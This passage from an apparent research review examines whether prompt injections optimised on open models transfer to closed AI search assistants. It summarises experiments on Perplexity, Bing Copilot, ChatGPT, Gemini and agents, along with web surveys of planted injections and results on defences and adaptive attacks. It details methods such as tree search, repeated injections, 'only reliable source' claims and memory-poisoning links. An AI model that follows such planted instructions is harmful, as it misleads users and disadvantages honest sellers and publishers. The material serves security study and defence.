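In a separate transfer test, they optimised text on GPT-5-nano and used it unchanged on other models. On 16 banking tasks with a single attacker goal, it succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On eight mixed tests from all four AgentDojo settings, it succeeded 48.3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% on Gemini. The large change on Gemini suggests that the choice of tests matters at least as much as the choice of target model, and eight tests is a very small sample. GPT-5-nano is also closed,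 so even the high success rates show only that injections can transfer between closed models.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with much newer models and ran into the problem that a generator can't learn when the target resists every attempt, because it never receives a reward. An earlier method, RL-Hammer, is meant to avoid this by training the generator on an easy model and the real target together. With the open Llama-3.1-8B as the easy model, it still had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. This wasn't a pure transfer attack, since RL-Hammer also queries the target, but training on a weak open model didn't help even with that access.

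Yin and colleagues instead trained their generator, initially the open Qwen3-4B, to attack a series of increasingly resistant models: GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra. Each had to be weak enough for the generator to succeed occasionally from the start. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 test cases, the finished generator succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts on Terra. The choice of first model made a large difference. A generator that began with GPT-5-nano and moved on to Luna reached 66.3% on Luna, while one that began with the weaker GPT-4o-mini reached 0.4%.

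They then used the generator on six models not involved in its training. The table compares it with a standard handwritten attack.

| Target | Handwritten attack | Generator, single attempt | Generator, at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
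| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hardened against injections | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

The untrained generator had almost no success on any of the six, so the success came from the training. These results are good evidence that optimised injections can work on a recent closed model that the attacker has never queried, even one from a different developer. They don't show that training against an open model would have been enough.

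The attacker also had an easier task than the owner of a web page would. The generator received the user's task in each test and wrote a new injection for it, but the owner of a fixed page can't tailor the injection to each user's task. The single-attempt column is the relevant one for a page with one injection. The handwritten attack was a widely known template, so a less familiar one might have done better than 0%.

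Attacks can also keep working after a closed model is updated, so an attacker may not have to start again with each new version. Yin and colleagues trained the generator further on Muse-Spark-1.2, where its single-attempt success rate rose to 61.9%. Without more training, it still succeeded 45.4% of the time on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant to injections.

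The obvious next experiment is to train a generator only on a series of open models and then test it on closed ones. In the transfer tests, the generator trained on Terra also succeeded easily against DeepSeek and the hardened Qwen model, which suggests that a generator trained only on those two could collect plenty of rewards without learning what works on Terra. It would have to learn more to earn rewards against open models that resisted injections as well as Terra does, so better-defended open models could also be more useful for training attacks.

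## Tests on live search products

A test on a live product includes steps that a test with a ready-made prompt skips. Researchers can't control those steps, but they can choose how the page containing the injection reaches the product. They can give the assistant the page's address, ask it to search a site they own, or ask an ordinary question and hope it finds the page.

### From GPT-4 Turbo to Perplexity

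The Perplexity experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues is the result most often cited as evidence of transfer. They collected manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of product, from shampoo to lawn mowers, with eight brands of each. In each category, they tried to promote the product that ranked lowest on average. On GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, a CHUWI tablet usually ranked in the bottom half of the list, but it consistently came first when an injection was placed before the text of its page.

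The table gives averages over the 50 categories. The gains are in ranking-score points, where first place is worth eight.

| Model that ranked the products | Source model | Mean gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.94% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 76.23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.53% |
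| Sonar Large Online | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.89 | 54.23% |

Only the last row involves transfer. Sonar Large Online, a model Perplexity offered through its API, could open web pages. Pfrommer and colleagues put the pages on their own server, under random addresses so that a product's name in the address couldn't sway the model. They gave Sonar the addresses and asked it to evaluate the pages. They reused the injections from the GPT-4 Turbo runs without rewording them for Sonar. Together, the two averages imply that a typical promoted product rose from between sixth and seventh place to between third and fourth.

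That is a large effect for text that nobody had tuned to the target, but it isn't evidence of transfer from an open model, because GPT-4 Turbo is closed. Pfrommer and colleagues could have tested this more directly, since they also optimised injections on two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, but they report only the transfer from GPT-4 Turbo.

The fall from 83% to 54% doesn't isolate the effect of changing models, because other things changed too. GPT-4 Turbo had received short, cleaned extracts with one injection at the front, while Sonar fetched whole pages that each contained 15 copies of the injection. The promoted products were also the ones GPT-4 Turbo ranked lowest, and Sonar ranked some of them higher to begin with. Pfrommer and colleagues didn't run tree search on Sonar, so the result can't be compared with a direct attack. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a direct attack closed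 only 58% of the gap. The transferred text may have lost little of its effect if Sonar is similarly hard to attack, or much more if Sonar is an easy target.

The experiment also lacks a handwritten control, so tree search may have contributed little to the result. Repeating the injection 15 times may have had a large effect. If each copy independently had a 20% chance of reaching the prompt, at least one would get through 96% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁵), compared with 20% for a single copy. In practice the copies would tend to survive or fail together, so the benefit would be smaller, but a shop that put one injection on its page could still expect a weaker effect than the table shows.

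Pfrommer and colleagues also tried Perplexity's public search tool, which had no API in May 2024. They chose blenders because the attack had worked relatively well on that category in Sonar, where it raised a Smeg blender's mean score from 1.6 to 5.5. The tool seemed to use no more than three of the URLs a user supplied, so they gave it the Smeg page and two competitors' pages and rotated their order. Without the injection, it hesitated to recommend any of the three and drew on other sources it had found. With the injection, it consistently recommended the Smeg. Two of the answers repeated word for word a sentence supplied in the injection, so the change was hardly a coincidence. But the test covered only one product and a handful of answers, and the researchers call the result "both anecdotal and ephemeral".

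### The open model behind Sonar

Outsiders could access Sonar only through Perplexity, but Perplexity probably built it from an open model. In Perplexity's help-centre page *What advanced AI models are included in a Perplexity Pro subscription?*, Gomez describes Sonar Large as built on Llama 3.1 70B and trained in-house to work with Perplexity's search engine. The experiment must have used an earlier version, because Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until July 2024.

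The evidence for the earlier version is less direct. In January 2024, Willison (2024) noted that Perplexity was using variants of Llama 70B and Mistral 7B. A third-party catalogue entry, LLM Reference's *Llama 3 Sonar Large 32K Online*, gives a release date of 5 May 2024 and a size of 70 billion parameters. The name and size suggest it was based on Llama 3 70B, the model that was easiest to manipulate in the table above. If so, in the best-known transfer result, the attack transferred from a closed model to a product based on an open one, which is nearly the reverse of what people take the result to demonstrate.

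A closed product based on open weights should be an easier target for a transfer attack. Fine-tuning starts from parameters that anyone can download, and it usually leaves the architecture and tokeniser unchanged, so an attacker can optimise on a public model that is similar to the target. GCG computes gradients for the same tokens the product uses, and tree search relies on answers that are likely to resemble the product's. In Hofer and colleagues' agent experiments, text optimised on a small Qwen model kept much more of its effect on larger Qwen models than on closed models from other developers. Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, but Meta had trained those models separately, so they were probably less alike than a model and its fine-tuned version.

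Injections optimised on Llama 3 70B might therefore have worked better on Sonar than the ones from GPT-4 Turbo did. But they might have failed if Perplexity's training had changed how the model treated instructions in web pages. Either result would be better evidence about products built on open models than about assistants that run on GPT or Gemini.

An attacker would also have to keep up with changes to the model. NVIDIA, whose software Perplexity used for fine-tuning, reports that Perplexity had a new version of Sonar within a few days of a new open model's release. Subscribers could also choose other models, including GPT-4 Omni, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, according to Gomez. The owner of a web page therefore can't know which model will read it.

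### Handwritten injections on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested injections on Bing Copilot and Perplexity that they wrote by hand, without an optimisation algorithm. They borrowed some ideas from Greshake and colleagues and kept formats they had seen work. The study can't show transfer because it used no source model, but it gives an idea of how well an attacker could do without one.

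The researchers set up 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on a site they controlled. These pages ranked too low to appear in a general search, so the user's request named the products and told the assistant to look on that site. The assistant did run a search, but the pages had few or no competing results from other sites.

In one test, Bing always recommended both of two comparable cameras when neither camera's page contained an injection. After the researchers added an injection to the first camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the second. Bing had already been recommending the first camera every time, so the injection could only have helped it by reducing the second camera's rate, to 40% or less.

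In a harder test, the invented cameras competed with real ones from well-known brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an injection and 59.4% of the time with a few lines of handwritten injection text. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

Another test addressed the objection that real users don't name a site to search. Nestaas and colleagues put an injection on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked near the top of searches for the laboratory. The injection told the assistant to call that page the only reliable source about the laboratory and to leave out its official website. They then asked about the laboratory and let the assistant search as usual. For each model on Perplexity, they ran ten trials and counted the ones in which the model read the page.

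| Assistant | Trials in which it read the page | Answers with the dictated claim | Answers that left out the official website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, default model | 8 of 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Perplexity with GPT-4 Omni | 8 of 10 | 8 | 8 |

Every answer based on the page contained the claim. The success rate over all ten trials was 70% or 80%, and the only failures were in retrieving the page. Claude 3 Opus cited the official website in five answers, but four of those cited it to warn the user about the site. Bing Copilot made an equivalent claim in all five of its trials. These samples are small, and a search for a laboratory by name has far fewer competing pages than a search for the best camera. Still, the test shows that injections can work on closed assistants after a normal search.

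A page may not need a high search rank to have this kind of influence. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot about popular people, films, recipes and other topics, and checked how the pages it read ranked in Bing's ordinary results. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth, usually past the first page of results.

The injection can also be on a page other than the promoted product's. In a test with invented news sites, an injection on one site made Bing cite only stories from another in up to 25% of trials. It worked best when its page was the last one Bing read. In 80% of the successful trials, Bing didn't mention that page, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect it.

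The wording of the user's question also mattered. When the user asked for the "best" camera and the injection used the same word, the promoted camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% for other wordings. A seller who can guess how customers phrase their questions can exploit this without access to any model.

In 2024, the attack on Bing succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials when only one of four competing pages had a handwritten injection, which left almost no room for optimisation to improve the success rate. A fair test of optimised injections needs a product that resists handwritten ones, as the newest models in the agent experiments did. Microsoft acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it in March 2024 and said it was adding protections, so the 2024 success rates may no longer apply.

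### When every competitor injects

If an injection helps one seller, its rivals have a reason to use one too. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot, and Claude 3 Opus through Perplexity, to choose among four products, and varied how many of the four product pages contained an injection. A seller did better by injecting than by not injecting, however many rivals had already done so. But the more sellers injected, the less often the assistants recommended any of them. When several pages contained injections, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything.

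Nestaas and colleagues describe this as a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Here is an example with two tablet makers, A and B, and invented numbers. Each cell shows how many tablets each maker sells per 100 shoppers who consult the assistant.

| | B doesn't inject | B injects |
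|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't inject** | A sells 40, B sells 40 | A sells 5, B sells 70 |
| **A injects** | A sells 70, B sells 5 | A sells 25, B sells 25 |

Injecting raises A's sales from 40 to 70 tablets if B holds back, and from 5 to 25 if B injects too. The same is true for B, so both inject and sell 25 tablets each, when they could have sold 40 each if neither had.

The table uses sales because the recommendation rate alone would not show the dilemma. In the two-camera test, Bing recommended both cameras every time before the attack, so the first camera's rate could not rise. An attack would benefit its maker only because Bing would stop recommending the other camera to some shoppers.

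The dilemma also depends on what the assistant does when it finds two injections. In the example, 30 sales disappear because the assistant sometimes refuses to choose. If it always picked one of the two tablets at random, each maker would still sell 40. But shoppers would be worse off, since the recommendation would no longer depend on which tablet suited them.

Optimisation may become worthwhile once several sellers use injections. The first seller to inject needs only a text that beats ordinary pages, which a handwritten one did easily in 2024. Once rivals have handwritten injections too, a seller needs one that beats theirs, and could search for it cheaply on an open model. This is a guess, because Nestaas and colleagues didn't test optimised injections against handwritten ones.

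### ChatGPT search and other later tests

*HackedGPT*, a report on ChatGPT by the security company Tenable, covers both pages whose address the user supplies and pages that the assistant finds. For the first case, Tenable posted instructions in the comments section of blogs it had set up. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise one of the blogs, the assistant followed the instructions in the comment. Anyone who can comment on a popular site could try the same thing without owning it.

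For the second test, Tenable built websites on niche topics with distinctive names to find out whether an injection on an indexed page could reach someone who only asked a question. It could, and eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk* lists the attack among seven techniques Tenable documented. The narrow topics limited the number of competing pages, as the laboratory's name did in the GitHub test. Both tests show that an injection can get through a real search, but neither measures how often one would succeed for a common shopping question.

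The ChatGPT tests also showed that an attack may have to work on two models in turn, which a single prompt doesn't reproduce. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, ChatGPT passed searching and browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's saved memories. To steal those memories, an injection had to make SearchGPT output new instructions, which ChatGPT then had to follow. Optimising such an attack on an open model would mean imitating both closed models and the hand-over between them. A seller who wants a better ranking has an easier task, because SearchGPT may only need to return a slanted summary, which ChatGPT then passes on.

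These tests mainly used GPT-4o. According to TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws*, OpenAI fixed some of the problems in GPT-5 but not others.

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* tested Perplexity again in 2025, in two case studies using eight of its model options, including Sonar Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. In one, malicious online documentation compromised the answers. In the other, text on fake websites led Perplexity to treat the sites as official. According to the paper, this took only basic web development and no search optimisation. Handmade pages could therefore mislead assistants built on models from several companies.

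Tests of AI browsers are less closely related to search. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack by the browser company Brave on Perplexity's Comet. A user asked Comet to summarise the page on screen, and instructions in that page made Comet fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. The page was already open, so the attack did not test retrieval.

Some newer studies avoid live products so that they can control what the model reads. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, consumer technology and law, each under one clean condition and six kinds of attack, for 4,004 cases in total. One of its experiments ran an agent on cached search results. Caching means every model can read the same pages before and after the manipulation, which a live search engine can't guarantee. However, the experiment can't show whether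 a live search would have returned the manipulated page.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) keeps the search step but replaces the web with its own index. It covers 20 product categories, with 18 generated pages for each, and lets an agent search in several rounds. In one attack, three promotional pages each end with an instruction for AI assistants to put the product first. Another attack uses no instructions. One page draws attention to a particular measurement without naming the promoted product, and two others report that the product leads on that measurement by a wide margin. An agent that reads the first page may then search for the measurement and find the other two. A page's chance of being retrieved can therefore depend on what the assistant has already read, although the earlier calculation treated it as a property of the page.

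The table below covers only tests on live products, namely Perplexity, Bing Copilot and ChatGPT. No test involved Google's AI answers. In every test with an ordinary search, people wrote the injections by hand rather than optimising them on an open-weight model. The experiments that did start from an open-weight model, such as those by Jin and colleagues and by Xing and colleagues, gave the closed model a ready-made list of products.

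| Test | Source model | Product queried during optimisation? | How the page reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfrommer and colleagues, Sonar Large Online | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | No | The researchers supplied the address |
| Pfrommer and colleagues, Perplexity's search tool | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | No | The researchers supplied the address, and the tool added other sources |
| Nestaas and colleagues, products on Bing Copilot and Perplexity | None (handwritten) | Only informal trial and error | A search that named the researchers' site |
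| Nestaas and colleagues, GitHub page on Bing Copilot and Perplexity | None (handwritten) | Only informal trial and error | An ordinary search for the laboratory |
| Tenable, blog comments on ChatGPT | None (handwritten) | No optimisation | The user asked about a particular blog |
| Tenable, indexed pages on ChatGPT | None (handwritten) | No optimisation | An ordinary search on a niche topic |
| *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Perplexity with eight models | None (handmade pages) | No optimisation | Web pages without search optimisation |
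| Brave, Comet browser | None (handwritten) | No optimisation | The user had the page open |

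## Manipulation reported outside the laboratory, and what is at stake

Journalists have run small tests on live assistants, and security teams have searched the web for injections that site owners have published. None of their reports describes a text optimised on an open-weight model or by any search algorithm. Most people who try to manipulate AI answers seem to use stock phrases or just publish a false claim.

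### Two tests by journalists

In December 2024, the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search tool, then available to paying customers, by asking it to summarise web pages containing hidden text (Evershed, 2024, *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*). One test used a fake review page for a camera. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT gave a normal answer when it first read a control version without hidden text. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that when the page contained a hidden instruction to be positive, ChatGPT praised the camera despite the page's poor ratings. Hidden text without any instruction also changed the answer.

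The control page makes it likely that the hidden text caused the change, but the reports don't say how many times the Guardian repeated each test. The Guardian also told ChatGPT which site to visit, so its test, like Tenable's with blog comments, didn't show whether ChatGPT would find the page on its own. The result from hidden text without an instruction suggests that training a model to ignore commands in web pages would not be enough to protect users, because the model can still rely on false content.

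The BBC's test, from February 2026, relied entirely on false content. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain says he published an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. The article cited results from a supposed contest in South Dakota. Germain confirmed that this had worked on ChatGPT. He had been following up a tip that people were manipulating AI answers this way all over the internet.

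Germain's article planted a claim but gave the model no instruction, so it was not a prompt injection. The test was also unusually easy. Hardly anyone else can have written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so a search would find little to contradict him. A false claim about a popular camera would have to compete with hundreds of genuine reviews. Neither the Guardian nor the BBC needed a source model, and none appears in the accounts of their tests.

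### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Companies have tried something similar for profit. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to promote a business. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Microsoft describes all 31 as real businesses, not scammers, and one was a security vendor.

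The links typically sat behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation, without retrieving any of the company's pages.

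Microsoft traced the technique to free tools, including a ready-made software package, whose promoters call them a way to "build presence in AI memory". The published examples follow the same pattern with different company names and subjects, which suggests most companies filled in a template. Microsoft doesn't report any optimisation.

Microsoft's report doesn't give a success rate either. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Even a high success rate would be weak evidence about injections in web pages, because the assistant receives this text as the user's own message, which it is designed to follow. The report is better evidence about companies, since it shows that dozens of ordinary businesses were willing to manipulate an assistant once doing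 so was as easy as installing a plug-in. If somebody packaged an optimiser in the same way, a shop could use it without understanding how it works.

### Surveys of live web pages

The largest survey is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Its researchers took 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and found that more than half were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, but confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table shows what the injections were for; some had more than one aim.

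| Apparent aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Reputation manipulation is the aim closest to product ranking. It includes 1,040 injections that promote a product or other content and 502 that instruct the model to give a positive review. Another 542 instruct the model to cite a particular source, but these appear on only two hosts. One host repeats the same text on 540 pages, telling the model to treat the page as the authority on its subject and trust no other source. Nestaas and colleagues used the same idea in their GitHub test.

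The injections in this group are crudely worded. All but one of the 1,521 are instructions to the model to abandon its task and do something else. Across the whole collection, 95% of the injections use one of 54 templates.

To test whether such text works, the researchers chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The closed models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in 201. The reported rates imply that all five successes came from plain-text pages, a success rate of 2.5% for that format. The smallest open models followed the injection in 8% of plain-text trials.

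These rates are far below those of Nestaas and colleagues, whose handwritten claim appeared in every answer based on the injected page. The models, the task and the kind of request all differed. A common template in the survey is an instruction to output a string of random numbers, which is unrelated to summarising a page. An instruction to name a certain camera fits a shopping assistant user's question much better. The sample was also drawn from injections of every kind, so 2.5% is a poor estimate for promotional ones.

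Google published its own survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches, and had people check the results. It found businesses telling assistants to promote them over others. One prompt was much more elaborate than the rest and seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation suite. This is the closest example of machine-made text in the surveys, but a program can fill in a template without testing the result on a model, and Google doesn't say that this prompt was tested.

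Google also reports that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This category covers data theft and destructive commands, while search optimisation is listed separately. Google also gives no absolute numbers, so the survey can't show whether promotional injections are becoming more common, although people often quote the 32% figure as a sign that injections are spreading.

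Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases in March 2026. A site impersonating a betting company had a line in its footer presenting the site as the only trusted source. Hidden text on the website of a spa in Costa Rica told the model to write a favourable review and compare the spa well with its competitors. About 85% of the injections in Unit 42's data relied on what it calls social engineering, such as claiming special authority or pretending that the request is part of a compliance check.

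A page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts in different forms, aimed at AI systems that screen advertisements. Someone who can't see how a filter works may find it easier to repeat a demand in many forms than to search for the most effective one. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an ad checker in actual use.

### Why optimised text could go unnoticed

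The surveys could easily have missed optimised injections because they began with lists of familiar phrases. So did a search by the security company Forcepoint, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers alongside Google's. A string of tokens generated by GCG would not normally contain any of those phrases. Measuring the perplexity of each page would probably reveal such strings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that this method was considered but would have taken too much computing on more than a billion pages.

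The phrase lists would catch one kind of optimised text, a stock instruction surrounded by noise, as in the agent attacks by Hofer and colleagues. The reviewers looked at up to 1,000 characters of context, so they would probably have noticed the gibberish. The paper doesn't describe any such cases, which is modest evidence that attackers rarely use this kind of text on public pages.

Fluent optimised text, such as the output of RAF or tree search, is harder to recognise. Measuring its perplexity wouldn't expose it, and a reader couldn't tell whether an algorithm or a marketing department wrote it. Nor could a reader tell which model it was tuned on. An investigator could test a suspicious passage and several paraphrases of it on various open models. If the passage worked well on one model but lost its effect when reworded, it may have been tuned on that model. None of the surveys reports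 running this test.

Some pages also could not be checked. Common Crawl contains little social media, and a site can show an injection only to AI crawlers and a clean page to everyone else.

A simple calculation shows how little it means to find nothing. Suppose that a survey covers 100 pages with optimised injections and has a 1% chance of recognising each one. The chance that it recognises none is

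(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. If the chance of recognising each page were 50%, the survey would almost certainly find some. Nobody has measured this chance for optimised text, so the surveys can't rule out that it is already in use. They do show that many people who publish injections are content with handwritten ones.

### Whether optimisation is worth the trouble

That may be a sensible choice. Let N be the number of answers that an injection could influence, v the value of one altered answer to the attacker, and p the share of answers that each kind of text alters. Optimisation pays when

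N × v × (p_optimised − p_handwritten) > the extra cost.

Computing is a small part of that cost. If a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, Hofer and colleagues' GCG run for 18 tasks would cost about $66, and their tree search about $7. Skilled labour is likely to cost more. If a specialist charges $500 and each altered answer is worth 10 cents, an optimised text has to alter 5,000 more answers than a handwritten one to recover the fee. Over a million answers, that means a success rate half a percentage point higher.

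The experiments with closed models don't show that optimising text on an open model reliably gains even half a point over good handwritten text. An attacker also has to test the text on the product to find out whether it works there. Anyone who can do that easily may as well optimise the text directly on the product, which worked better in the experiments by Jin and colleagues.

The open model becomes more useful when tests on the product are slow, limited or likely to attract attention, because the attacker can use it to discard weak candidates first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 wording in 100 works on the product. An attacker who tests them one at a time needs 100 attempts on average. If screening on an open model leaves a group in which 1 in 10 works, the average falls to 10. This saves very little time through an API that answers in seconds, but if each attempt means waiting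 a week for a crawler to return, it cuts the search from almost two years to ten weeks. No experiment has measured how much such screening helps with a live search product.

Testing in public also leaves traces. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that 66% of the pages with Internet Archive copies from a year earlier already showed signs of an injection at that time. A company's published trial injections could be archived in the same way, while work on a downloaded model stays private until the company publishes the finished text.

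A page may also have to influence several assistants, because its owner can't choose which one reads it. An injection optimised over several open models might work on more assistants than one tuned to a single assistant. But if all the assistants are easy to query, an attacker can try a handwritten text on each of them. The need to influence several assistants is therefore a good reason to optimise on open models only if some of the assistants are hard to test or change too often for test results to stay valid.

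Sites that try to manipulate AI search answers also risk being caught. Google's spam policies now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google may take action against sites that break the policy, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification, since Google added no new rules.

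The definition depends on what the text is meant to do, so it covers optimised and handwritten injections alike, and a planted false claim could count as spam too. The policies also cover ordinary search results, so a shop that gets most of its customers from Google would risk its place there as well as in AI answers. But Google has to recognise the text before it can act, which favours fluent injections. The definition is also limited to Google Search, so it doesn't clearly cover a page that targets only ChatGPT or Perplexity.

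Attackers could use optimised injections more if more assistants resist familiar templates but still follow some optimised injections, as several closed models did in experiments by Yin and colleagues. Google expects attackers to become more active and sophisticated, partly because AI agents are making their work cheaper.

### Small success rates and the people they affect

An injection that alters 1% of 100,000 answers alters 1,000 of them. The page's owner writes the text once, at no extra cost for each further question, so a success rate too low to be useful against one person can be worthwhile against many. The 1% must already account for cases where the page is not retrieved or the injection does not survive to reach the model. If the model instead obeyed 1% of the injections that reached it, the retrieval and survival rates from the earlier invented example (30% and 70%) would leave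 only 210 altered answers.

The same average can also affect people differently. If each answer has a 1% chance of being altered, a shopper who asks again will probably get an unaltered one. But if the injection works every time on one question in a hundred and never on the others, everyone who asks that question is misled, and asking again doesn't help. The total is still 1,000 if people ask all the questions equally often.

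Users bear the most direct harm, though how much depends on the subject. A recommendation for a slightly worse kettle does a shopper little harm, but several of the promotional prompts Microsoft found were on health and finance sites. Microsoft gives hypothetical examples. In one, a business owner asks whether to put the company's reserves into cryptocurrency, and the assistant, told to favour a trading platform, plays down the risk. In another, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant doesn't mention its unmoderated chat. Microsoft doesn't report any actual victims, though people who get a slanted answer may never find out.

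Honest sellers lose when a competitor uses an injection. If it lifts a tablet from eighth place to first, the seven tablets that were above it each drop one place. Nobody tells their makers, who may see only that sales have fallen. If they find out, they have a reason to start injecting too, which leads to the prisoner's dilemma described in the previous section.

Publishers can similarly lose citations, because an assistant that has learned to treat one outlet as the most reliable may stop sending readers to the others. A publisher's own site can also carry someone else's injection. In the Common Crawl part of the large survey, 220 of the 12,075 injections were in comments and other user-posted text, across 81 hosts. Microsoft points out that an assistant told to trust a site might also trust the comments on it.

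Publishers and other site owners write injections too, often to protect their work. The survey counted 2,051 in which site owners assert copyright, for example by forbidding AI developers to train on a page. Google treats some injections as helpful, such as an instruction to add relevant context to a summary. Treating every sentence addressed to an AI system as an attack would therefore also flag site owners who are only trying to control how others use their pages.

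## What defences do to a transferred injection

An attacker who relies on transfer finishes an injection before it reaches the target's defences. If a defence blocks it, the attacker can't tell which one did or revise the wording in response. A transferred injection may therefore fail against a defence that the same attacker could beat with repeated access to the product.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised on Gemini 2.0. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. The 18% is a transfer rate, but between two closed models from the same developer. When an attacker could query Gemini 2.5 directly about 2,000 times, tree search found an injection that worked in 94.6%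 of tests involving a calendar. That rate is for the best injection in that one scenario.

A defence that stops fixed attacks may offer little protection against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates had been near zero in most of the defences' original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

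For an attacker who can't adapt to the defence, the relevant rate is the one measured against fixed attacks, but only if those attacks resemble the transferred text. Many evaluations reuse well-known prompts, and a newly optimised injection could succeed more often than those.

### Token noise and readable text

Shi and colleagues also tested several defences on Gemini 2.0 by trying to make it copy a user's passport number into a calendar event. They optimised the fixed injections on the undefended model and the adaptive ones with the defence in place. Two of their methods produce the kinds of text described earlier. Beam search adds a suffix of random tokens, and tree search writes readable prose. The table gives the success rate of the best injection from each method.

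| Defence | Token noise, fixed | Token noise, adaptive | Readable text, fixed | Readable text, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | – | 100% | – |
| Marking untrusted text | 13.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Classifier | 0.4% | 14.8% | 37.6% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 97.8% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The fixed columns overstate how well a transfer-only attacker would do. The underlying model was the same throughout, and the researchers picked the best injection after testing all of them on the defended model, which an attacker who can't query the target couldn't do.

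Across eight defences and three attack methods, adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones in 8 of 24 combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search a poor signal to follow without making the model any safer. The low success rates for adaptive attacks in the table may therefore reflect a failed search.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's and the user's instructions over anything it reads in a web page. For Gemini 2.5, Google's researchers generated varied conversations in which the model used tools, and inserted injections that had worked. They then produced responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on those.

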